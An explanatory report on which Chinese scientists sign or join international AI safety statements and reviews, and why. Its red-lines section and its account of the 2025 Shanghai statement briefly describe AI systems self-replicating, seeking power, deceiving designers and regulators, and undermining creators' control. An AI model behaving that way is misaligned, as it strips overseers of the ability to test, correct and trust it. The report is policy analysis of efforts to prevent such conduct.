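# Chinese scientists in international AI safety consensus statements: who signs and why

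## The three processes and the Chinese experts who take part

Since 2023, a small group of senior Chinese computer scientists and policy scholars has joined foreign colleagues in warning that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, could cause a catastrophe. Many of the warnings are about loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's effective control and people cannot easily regain it.

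The Chinese experts take part in three international processes. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, each ending in a signed statement. The Singapore Consensus is a list of AI safety research priorities that came out of meetings in Singapore in 2025 and 2026. The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence on AI risks, which governments commissioned at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England.

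An expert's name means something different in each process, and in some of them it means rather little, so adding up these appearances doesn't show what Chinese scientists think, let alone China's position.

### How each process works

IDAIS is the smallest of the three and the only one in which people sign statements. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI ran the event with a Berkeley research centre and the Ditchley Foundation. The Safe AI Forum, the FAR.AI project that took over the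 series, became an independent non-profit in 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

The five meetings so far took place in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The participants write the statements themselves. In London, they drafted and signed theirs over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Local institutions co-host the meetings. In Shanghai, the co-hosts were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists also presented their statements to senior Chinese officials.

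Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the meetings to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met and helped prepare the ground for nuclear arms treaties. The comparison describes the format well but deserves some caution as a prediction, because the magazine's publisher co-hosted the Venice meeting and Pugwash owes its reputation to treaties that governments later signed.

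In 2025 an eight-member planning committee, which included Ya-Qin Zhang and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, prepared a consultation draft of the Singapore Consensus based on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen earlier research agendas. Everyone at a conference on 26 April, more than 100 people from 11 countries, received the draft, and it was revised several times in response to their comments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) covers only technical research and leaves out policy research. It also points to work that rivals could share with little disadvantage to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus exchange information on aviation safety.

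Chinese experts had a larger role in the second edition, in 2026. Five of the 14 members of the steering committee work at Chinese institutions: Xue, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Brian Tse, who leads Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that links Chinese and foreign safety experts. None of the five writing coordinators in 2025 came from a Chinese institution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) has three lead writers, including Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. Another coordinator and two members of the secretariat are also from Concordia AI.

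The International AI Safety Report is the most formal of the three. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it and provides part of the secretariat. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the second full edition, and outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to three sets of reviewers: an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of leading researchers who serve as senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to adopt and had full discretion over the content, so no government approves the text. The report makes no policy recommendations.

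The UK government drew the guiding principles from similar efforts such as the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) sets out procedures that allow the writers to record dissenting views if disagreement persists.

### What a name commits a person to

Signing an IDAIS statement commits a person to more than taking part in the other two processes does. The statements make demands of governments and developers, and the signatories helped write them. In Beijing in March 2024, for example, they called for red lines, meaning AI capabilities or behaviours that must never be developed or allowed. Signatories therefore take a public position on policy under their own names. Their signatures don't bind any institution, though, and aren't by themselves evidence that the Chinese government agrees.

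The Singapore Consensus commits its contributors to a research agenda, which is much easier to accept. They give their views "in their individual capacities", and the 2025 list names conference participants who took part in the process, including civil servants and staff of competing AI companies. Being listed means that a person attended, had the chance to object to the text and was content to be named. Committee membership means more because the committee shapes the draft.

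The 2026 list includes people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, while the 2025 list had nobody from a major Chinese AI company. The change probably means that these firms now see some value in having staff take part, but Bengio and colleagues do not present it as a commitment by any company.

Expert Advisory Panel members are the only participants here chosen by governments. Their nomination is therefore the best evidence of official willingness to take part, but it is poor evidence of what they believe. Members give "technical feedback only", and the panel endorses no policy or regulatory approach. According to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, their role also includes sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries.

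No government nominates the senior advisers or the writers. Senior advisers review the draft, while members of the writing group contribute to the text. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including the writers. Yao's role as a senior adviser therefore does not show that Yao endorses the chapter on loss of control. The IDAIS statements and Yao's speeches are better evidence of Yao's views on that subject.

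### The people and their ties to the state

Tsinghua is the centre of this group. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains why that places its members close to government without making them officials. Chinese academics are a main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, and many advise senior figures in the Communist Party. University presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones. The seven most prominent participants still have quite different positions within this setting.

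Andrew Yao is primarily a scientist. As of June 2026, he was dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI. His tie to the state is mostly one of prestige. He is China's only Turing Award winner, and President Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter.

Singer and colleagues describe Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue also chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Xue was still dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance in spring 2026, according to the university's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026).

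Yi Zeng advises the government and runs an institute. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile, *Yi ZENG* (2025), Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and a member of the national committee on AI governance. The Beijing institute works roughly like an AI safety institute for the municipality. In March 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026) also named Zeng co-chair of its AI committee. The position is semi-official because China's cyberspace regulator organises the conference, as Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China notes.

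Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed and evaluates the safety of AI models. Zhou is the most recent of the seven to take part, having attended the Shanghai dialogue in 2025 and joined the Singapore steering committee in 2026.

Fu Ying, a career diplomat who rose to vice minister of foreign affairs, is the former government official in the group. By 2025 Fu led Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Fu has signed IDAIS statements but has no role in the other two processes.

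The two Zhangs both have business backgrounds. Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, and is now a chair professor at Tsinghua and founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed laboratory, but no longer heads a state laboratory. The 2025 Singapore Consensus lists two private affiliations for Zhang Hongjiang, as co-founder and chairman of the company WIZ.AI and as chief adviser to the One North Foundation.

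None of the seven is a serving minister or currently runs a frontier AI company. Other experts also represent Chinese science abroad. In February 2026, the UN published 40 candidates for its own scientific panel on AI, including two Chinese scientists, Song Haitao and Wang Jian (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*).

The table also includes two people from Concordia AI, Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who sign fewer statements but do more of the drafting. Its first column covers only the three IDAIS statements of 2023 and 2024.

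| Person | IDAIS statements signed, 2023–24 | Singapore Consensus 2025 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | 3 | – | Steering committee | Senior adviser, 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | 3 | Planning committee | Steering committee | Senior adviser, 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| Xue Lan | 2 | Planning committee | Steering committee | – |
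| Yi Zeng | 3 | Contributor | – | China's nominee, 2024 and 2025; still listed in July 2025 |
| Zhang Hongjiang | 3 | Contributor | – | – |
| Fu Ying | 2 | – | – | – |
| Zhou Bowen | – | – | Steering committee | – |
| Brian Tse | – | Contributor | Steering committee | – |
| Kwan Yee Ng | – | Contributor | Writing coordinator and secretariat | Writing group, 2024, 2025 and 2026 |

### China in the International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

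China has a seat on the Expert Advisory Panel because Britain invited it to Bletchley Park, a decision that was controversial at the time. The panel consists of nominees from the countries Britain invited, plus the UN, the European Union and, from the 2025 edition, the OECD.

The Chinese contingent has been small and stable. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition published in May 2024, lists four people from mainland Chinese institutions among 75 experts: Zeng as China's nominee, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang as senior advisers, and Ng in the writing group. The panel commented on that edition twice, first on its scope and later on the full draft. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, published in January 2025, lists the same four people in the same roles among 96 experts. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company,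 was one of its industry reviewers, and the report's secretariat thanked Concordia AI for comments.

In the February 2026 edition, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are again senior advisers and Ng is again a writer. None of the 18 industry reviewers is Chinese, but this may only reflect who answered the invitation. The edition lists China among the nominating countries but refers readers to a website for the members' names. The British government's list of 4 July 2025, when work on the edition was already under way, still named Zeng as China's nominee, so Zeng probably remained the nominee to the end, although a later change is possible.

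The United States is missing from the 2026 list of countries. It was on the panel for both earlier editions, and the July 2025 list named Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, as its nominee. In November 2025, the interim update *International AI Safety Report 2025* still reported 30 countries (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). By February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported 29 (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The withdrawal therefore became public only at the very end of the process. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one.

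US officials have given no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked. They may have disliked something in the text, but a general retreat from international commitments seems at least as likely, since the United States also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January.

China's presence on the panel is a little more informative now that the United States is absent. While every invited country was on the list, staying on it required no visible decision. After the United States declined, staying became a choice, though one that committed China to little, since the panel gives technical comments on a report that makes no recommendations.

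## 2023 and 2024: the first joint statements and the scientists' stated reasons

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese worries about advanced AI to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, before the dialogues began. In spring 2023, two American non-profits published open letters that people with such worries could sign.

### The open letters of 2023

The first statement was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

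Yi Zeng signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao that large models were developing fast enough to turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks (Shen, 2023). He said companies were all building such models, but few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought a six-month pause was necessary but not long enough to finish the work needed.

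Some other signatories had milder reasons. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes one who wanted big companies to coordinate their work better and did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, wanted time for universities to decide how students should use chatbots. Signing the pause letter is therefore weak evidence that a person feared a catastrophe.

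Zeng and three colleagues also surveyed 566 people across China about the proposal, anonymously and online, and published the results as *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023). About 27% supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it wouldn't work. But 91% of respondents, and 81% of those who worked on large models, wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in social services.

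The sample wasn't representative, so the exact percentages don't matter much, but the gap is large enough to be meaningful. Far more respondents supported rules (91%) than a pause (33%). The later dialogues also favored rules, and none of their first three statements calls for a pause.

The second letter was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 370 people had signed it when it launched in May 2023. According to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), the Chinese experts among them were Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The published list also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

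The sentence is alarming but contains no specific demands, which is probably why the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were willing to sign it along with their critics.

### From a warning to red lines and enforcement

Participants in the first dialogue, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, agreed that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity "in the coming decades" and that future systems might escape human control altogether. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives their demands in full. They wanted governments to require registration of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

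The participants also wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, but they didn't say what those red lines were.

The Beijing meeting of March 2024 supplied five, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication or improvement:** no system should have the ability to make copies or better versions of itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
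- **Power seeking:** no system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
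- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The other red lines depend on the last one, on deception, because a test for dangerous behaviour is useless if the system can fool the tester. The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system is able to do, so a model that could copy itself would cross the line even if it never copied itself. The limit on power seeking applies only to actions. Somebody still has to decide what "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" mean. The signatories acknowledged part of this problem by calling for methods to make the lines testable before systems came close to crossing them.

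They also proposed enforcing the lines by requiring developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross them, and by giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found their regulations good enough.

On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is weak evidence of agreement, since officials are usually polite to eminent guests and the organisers had reason to report a success.

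In Venice in September 2024, the participants turned to how states could enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals:

1. **Emergency preparedness.** An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities. States would agree on a minimum set of measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents and setting "tripwires", and would prepare plans for a severe accident.
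2. **Safety assurance.** A developer whose model passed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.
3. **Verification research.** Governments and philanthropists would fund independent work on ways to check safety claims made by companies and, eventually, by other states.

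The third proposal would be the most demanding for China and the United States. The methods it mentions include mechanisms built into AI chips, and states might one day use such methods to check claims such as each other's declarations of large training runs. Twelve people from Chinese institutions signed this text, which envisages foreign checks on Chinese computing. Signing was safer because the statement calls for research into these methods, not their use.

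As the plans became more detailed, some of the language became softer. The Beijing signatories wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks", but the word "existential" does not appear in the Venice statement. The spending target also became vaguer, going from a third of AI research budgets at Ditchley Park and Beijing to "a significant fraction" of global spending at Venice. Noema published a version of the Venice text, probably an earlier draft, that still had the third. These changes reveal little, because the Venice group was larger and included former politicians and a Singaporean official, and larger groups tend to settle on milder words.

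### How the Chinese group changed

Four of the 19 signatories at Ditchley Park worked at Chinese institutions. So did 13 of the signatories in Beijing, just over half of the total, and 12 in Venice, a little over a third. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* gives only 11 for Venice because it omits Ya-Qin Zhang, who also signed.

| Main affiliation | Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 |
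|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Yang Yaodong | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Xue, Fu, Yang Yaodong |
| Research institutes and laboratories | Zhang Hongjiang | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
| Companies and investors | – | Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Tian Suning (China Broadband Capital) | Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) |
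| **Total** | **4** | **13** | **12** |

Much of the jump in Chinese signatories at the Beijing meeting was due to its location. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the meeting, and its founding chairman, current chairman and director all signed. Local executives could attend without a long flight.

None of the four business figures signed again in Venice. Of their companies, only Zhipu AI had a signatory there, its chief scientist Tang Jie. Tian Tian signed the 2025 Shanghai statement, but Zhang Peng and Li Hang did not. The new signatories in Venice came mainly from research institutes in Shanghai, including two from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Eight people signed both 2024 statements, and none of them represented a company.

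According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Zhipu AI was the only Chinese frontier developer to join an international set of voluntary safety commitments for companies. Carnegie regards the absence of other Chinese frontier developers as a substantial limitation.

Between the Beijing and Venice meetings, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue also co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. *Science* published it on 20 May 2024. The paper's 25 authors warned that companies were shifting towards general systems that act and pursue goals on their own, and that this could soon greatly amplify AI's impact, including large-scale social harms and malicious use. Tsinghua University posted a full Chinese translation within a week and presented the paper as an achievement, so the Chinese scientists were not hiding these views from readers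 at home, whatever their motives.

### What each scientist fears

Zeng has given the fullest and most unusual account. In July 2023, Britain invited Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, to brief the UN Security Council at its first debate on AI. The Council's record, *9381st meeting* (2023), contains Zeng's whole speech, which he described as a "personal view".

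Zeng said that current AI, including generative AI, only processes information and has no real understanding, so nobody should trust it with decisions about life and death. It could still exploit human weaknesses such as distrust, without knowing what humans, life or death are. For this reason, Zeng thinks near-term AI already carries a risk of human extinction, long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Zeng's long-term concern is that people have not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and finding a solution may take decades.

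Many people who doubt that AI understands anything conclude that fears about it are overblown, but Zeng, who shares that doubt, concludes the opposite. Zeng's examples in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) are disinformation, growing hostility between people, and autonomous weapons. The weak point in the argument is that Zeng doesn't explain how these would kill everyone, though they could kill many people.

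Zeng's remedies are mostly institutional. In that essay, Zeng proposed a global AI safety committee open to every country. At the UN, Zeng proposed a Security Council working group, with humans always making the final decision on nuclear weapons. More recently, Zeng's emphasis has moved beyond prohibitions. *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a set of Zeng's slides, presents red lines as the passive part of the work and "symbiosis" between people and machines as the active part. Zeng still supports red lines, however, and endorsed a later international appeal for them, published by AI Red Lines. Zeng's view of current AI has not changed much either. In November 2025, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025), Zeng still distinguished AI as a science of intelligence from the information processing that people use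 every day.

Yao's main reason comes from his field, theoretical computer science. In July 2025 he told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Designers can often prove that a conventional algorithm will always return a correct answer. Nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large AI model will behave, and Yao thinks this matters more as such systems are used more commercially.

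TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) adds two specific fears, that future systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own or help create weapons of mass destruction. Both are among the Beijing red lines. Yao's position on deception is clearest in two joint texts, the fifth red line and the 2025 Shanghai statement, whose signatories warned that some systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' control.

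Yao is not pessimistic about AI. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said that AI had made managing data security 100 times harder. *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (Sun, 2024) reports that Yao also suggested world output could rise from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion if AI made everyone ten times as efficient. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they fit what Yao told Jin a year later, that people everywhere can live better if safety governance is done well.

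Ya-Qin Zhang has put more weight on investment and engineering. At Ditchley Park, Zhang called it crucial for governments and companies to "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering". *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang as saying in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as references for policy. Zhang is well placed to know, but is also a convener of the dialogues and named no policy. Ten days after the Venice meeting, Zhang's institute, the Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) at Tsinghua, reposted the organisers' summary of the statement as *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024).

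Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang agree with the assessment of the problem in these joint texts. Zhang signed all three statements, including the Ditchley Park warning of existential risk, while Xue signed in Beijing and then helped write the *Science* paper. Because the texts were drafted jointly, they are weak evidence of what either scientist would emphasize alone.

### Disagreements and doubters

The signatories differ most visibly on timing. A Chinese-language text on large models from Tsinghua AIR puts true artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, ten or even twenty years away. Yao told Jin in 2025 that it was arriving faster than expected. Some of this gap may reflect when the Tsinghua text was written, since it treats ChatGPT as the latest breakthrough and many people shortened their forecasts in the following years. In Venice, the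 group avoided committing to one timeline by writing that experts expect such systems in the coming decades and that many expect them imminently.

Zeng went further than the dialogues by signing the 2023 pause letter, but then described it in terms a government could accept. Zeng wrote in the June 2023 essay that neither open letter was meant to impede AI and that both sought its "steady and healthy development". This is a generous reading of the pause letter, which asks for a government moratorium.

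The strongest position on this point comes from a businessman, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, by then also known as Z.ai. In autumn 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight leading AI developers, and Zhang is the only one of their leaders who signed.

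How far safety should limit development remains less clear. The Beijing signatories would ban self-improvement without human approval, but the Tsinghua text lists AI agents that produce the next version of themselves among the main trends in the field. The two are compatible if a person approves each step, but a fast-moving company and a cautious regulator could both claim to follow the Beijing statement.

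Many people in China were less worried. The founder of the security company Qihoo 360 dismissed the calls for a pause, according to the South China Morning Post. Some respondents to Zeng's survey called the letter "just a show" because they believed nobody would really stop. Others thought the fears were meaningless because large models were overrated and could never have abilities beyond human imagination.

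More recently, Dong's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) criticizes the consensus itself. It describes how Chinese and foreign experts "nodded gravely" when Hinton warned a Shanghai audience in July 2025 that AI might threaten human survival. Dong sees a "profound paradox" behind this apparent agreement, since one conference after another has identified the same shared risks. The article appeared on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying has led, so there are doubts about the consensus very close to the people who sign the statements.

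### Government policy at the time

Chinese officials were talking about keeping AI under control before the first dialogue took place. At the Security Council meeting where Zeng spoke, Ambassador Zhang Jun called AI a double-edged sword. The current concerns Zhang listed were more conventional than Zeng's: privacy, false information, inequality, jobs and misuse by terrorists. But *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection compiled by MIRI, an American AI safety institute, also quotes Zhang as saying that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that the world must ensure "risks beyond human control do not occur".

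The scientists who went to Ditchley Park three months later were therefore in agreement with an official position when they warned about loss of control. They went beyond it by speaking of existential risk and making specific demands, such as audits and mandatory registration.

In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States and 26 other countries. According to China Daily, the governments recognised potentially catastrophic risks from AI and committed to cooperate on research and risk assessment. Signing it moved China's formal position closer to the scientists' position, though the declaration does not require governments to register or audit models.

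President Xi Jinping had announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks earlier, in October. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for testing based on levels of risk. It also states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. These last two points are aimed largely at American technology export restrictions, and the IDAIS statements contain nothing like them.

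At a plenum, or full meeting, in July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. This mattered because plenum decisions guide the work of ministries for years, but the call was only a short phrase in a passage on public security. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both "safety" and "security", so officials could satisfy the call by policing content and data without addressing loss of control. More detailed guidance came in September, the month of the Venice meeting, with the first AI Safety Governance Framework, issued under China's cyberspace regulator.

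## 2025: a Chinese safety network, Concordia AI and the rival explanations

In February 2025, several signatories of the early statements gained a semi-official platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). This network of Chinese institutions describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that Britain, the United States and others set up from late 2023.

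### China's answer to the safety institutes

China had a practical reason to want its own AI safety institute. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of safety institutes in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project, attributes China's exclusion at least partly to its lack of an institute to send. It is unclear whether the organisers would have admitted China even if it had had one.

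Fu Ying told a forum in Paris about the new network on 10 February, during the AI Action Summit, and the launch event took place the next day. The Institute for AI International Governance, Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua, also dates the official launch to February 2025 in its *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Singer and colleagues published their study of the network for Carnegie in June 2025, which is sometimes mistakenly given as the founding date. The idea is older, since Yi Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 that mentioned a network with almost the same name.

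The eight founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two government think tanks, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). There are two explanations for why China formed a network rather than a single institute, and both are probably true. According to Singer and colleagues, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had apparently been bidding to become China's safety institute, and a network meant the government didn't have to choose among them. Fu gave a more flattering reason in the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), saying that a network lets everyone take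 part and share what they know.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad, and at launch its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

CnAISDA has no power to test AI models or impose requirements on developers. As of October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Some of CnAISDA's members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, do evaluate models, but they did so before the network existed.

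Its relationship to the government was unclear at first. Fu said it had government support, and MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) called it "semi-governmental". In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's economic planning agency, publicly confirmed that the government had supported the network's creation. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes this as the first such confirmation by an official.

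The network is still mainly a place for talks, though it has since become slightly more technical. In July 2026 it held a closed evening event on testing and safety standards for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants, where Yao presented a Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation of frontier models.

### The year's joint texts

The first Singapore Consensus appeared on 8 May, less than two weeks after the conference. Besides Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang on the planning committee, Song and colleagues list 13 contributors from mainland Chinese institutions, six of them from Tsinghua. The text sorts technical safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release, and it includes a section on ways to assess the risk of losing control. A Chinese institution could support all of this without awkwardness, so the list is better evidence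 of who belongs to the international research community than of who is worried about AI risk.

The fourth IDAIS meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, produced a much sharper text. Its signatories stated that some existing AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. The earlier statements had mostly placed such dangers in the future. The group made three demands:

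- **Safety assurance:** developers of advanced models should have to carry out rigorous evaluations, including adversarial testing, and monitor the models before and after release.
- **Verifiable red lines:** countries should agree on things AI must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
- **Safe design:** researchers should develop systems that are safe from the start, so that safety is not something added later.

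According to the list IDAIS published, 15 of the 32 signatories worked at Chinese institutions. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were the only Chinese scientists to have signed all four statements up to that point. Fu and Xue signed for the third time. Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, who had signed the first three, are not on the list. Zhou Bowen is not on it either, although Zhou attended and two researchers from Zhou's laboratory signed. People miss meetings for many reasons, so these absences mean little on their own.

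The more important new signatories are Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who both work at CAICT, which advises the government, evaluates models and helps set standards. They were the first signatories from a government think tank of this kind. Their signatures don't commit CAICT to anything, but they mean that people who work daily on Chinese AI policy have endorsed a claim that current systems resist control.

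Nobody from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed in Shanghai, although three people linked to it had signed in Beijing and two in Venice. The United States had put the academy on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in March. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but Elmgren and colleagues expect it to discourage such contact, and it may have contributed to the lack of signatures from the academy. One of the academy's researchers still took part in the Singapore process in April.

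Zeng endorsed an open call for red lines in September, and Zhang Peng signed an open statement on superintelligence in October. The October statement goes well beyond the dialogues by calling for a ban on a whole class of AI.

### The Politburo and the Shanghai conference

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, held its second collective study session on AI. According to Singer and colleagues, the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. They see the session as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership.

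That may be right, but the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who has signed none of the IDAIS statements. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that July, Zheng warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop in ways humans can't predict or control. Concordia AI notes that he had not previously spoken publicly about frontier AI safety. Whether the concern had spread beyond the signatories or Zheng had reached it independently, such ideas could reach the Politburo through people who had not signed the statements.

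WAIC opened on 26 July, the day after the dialogue ended, and several signatories attended both. CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary there on development and safety, the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. Yao and Xue took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The plenary also released a new version of the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. Five more companies joined, and a new clause commits signatories to take part in global safety dialogues. Another clause now mentions risks in "frontier fields" without defining them.

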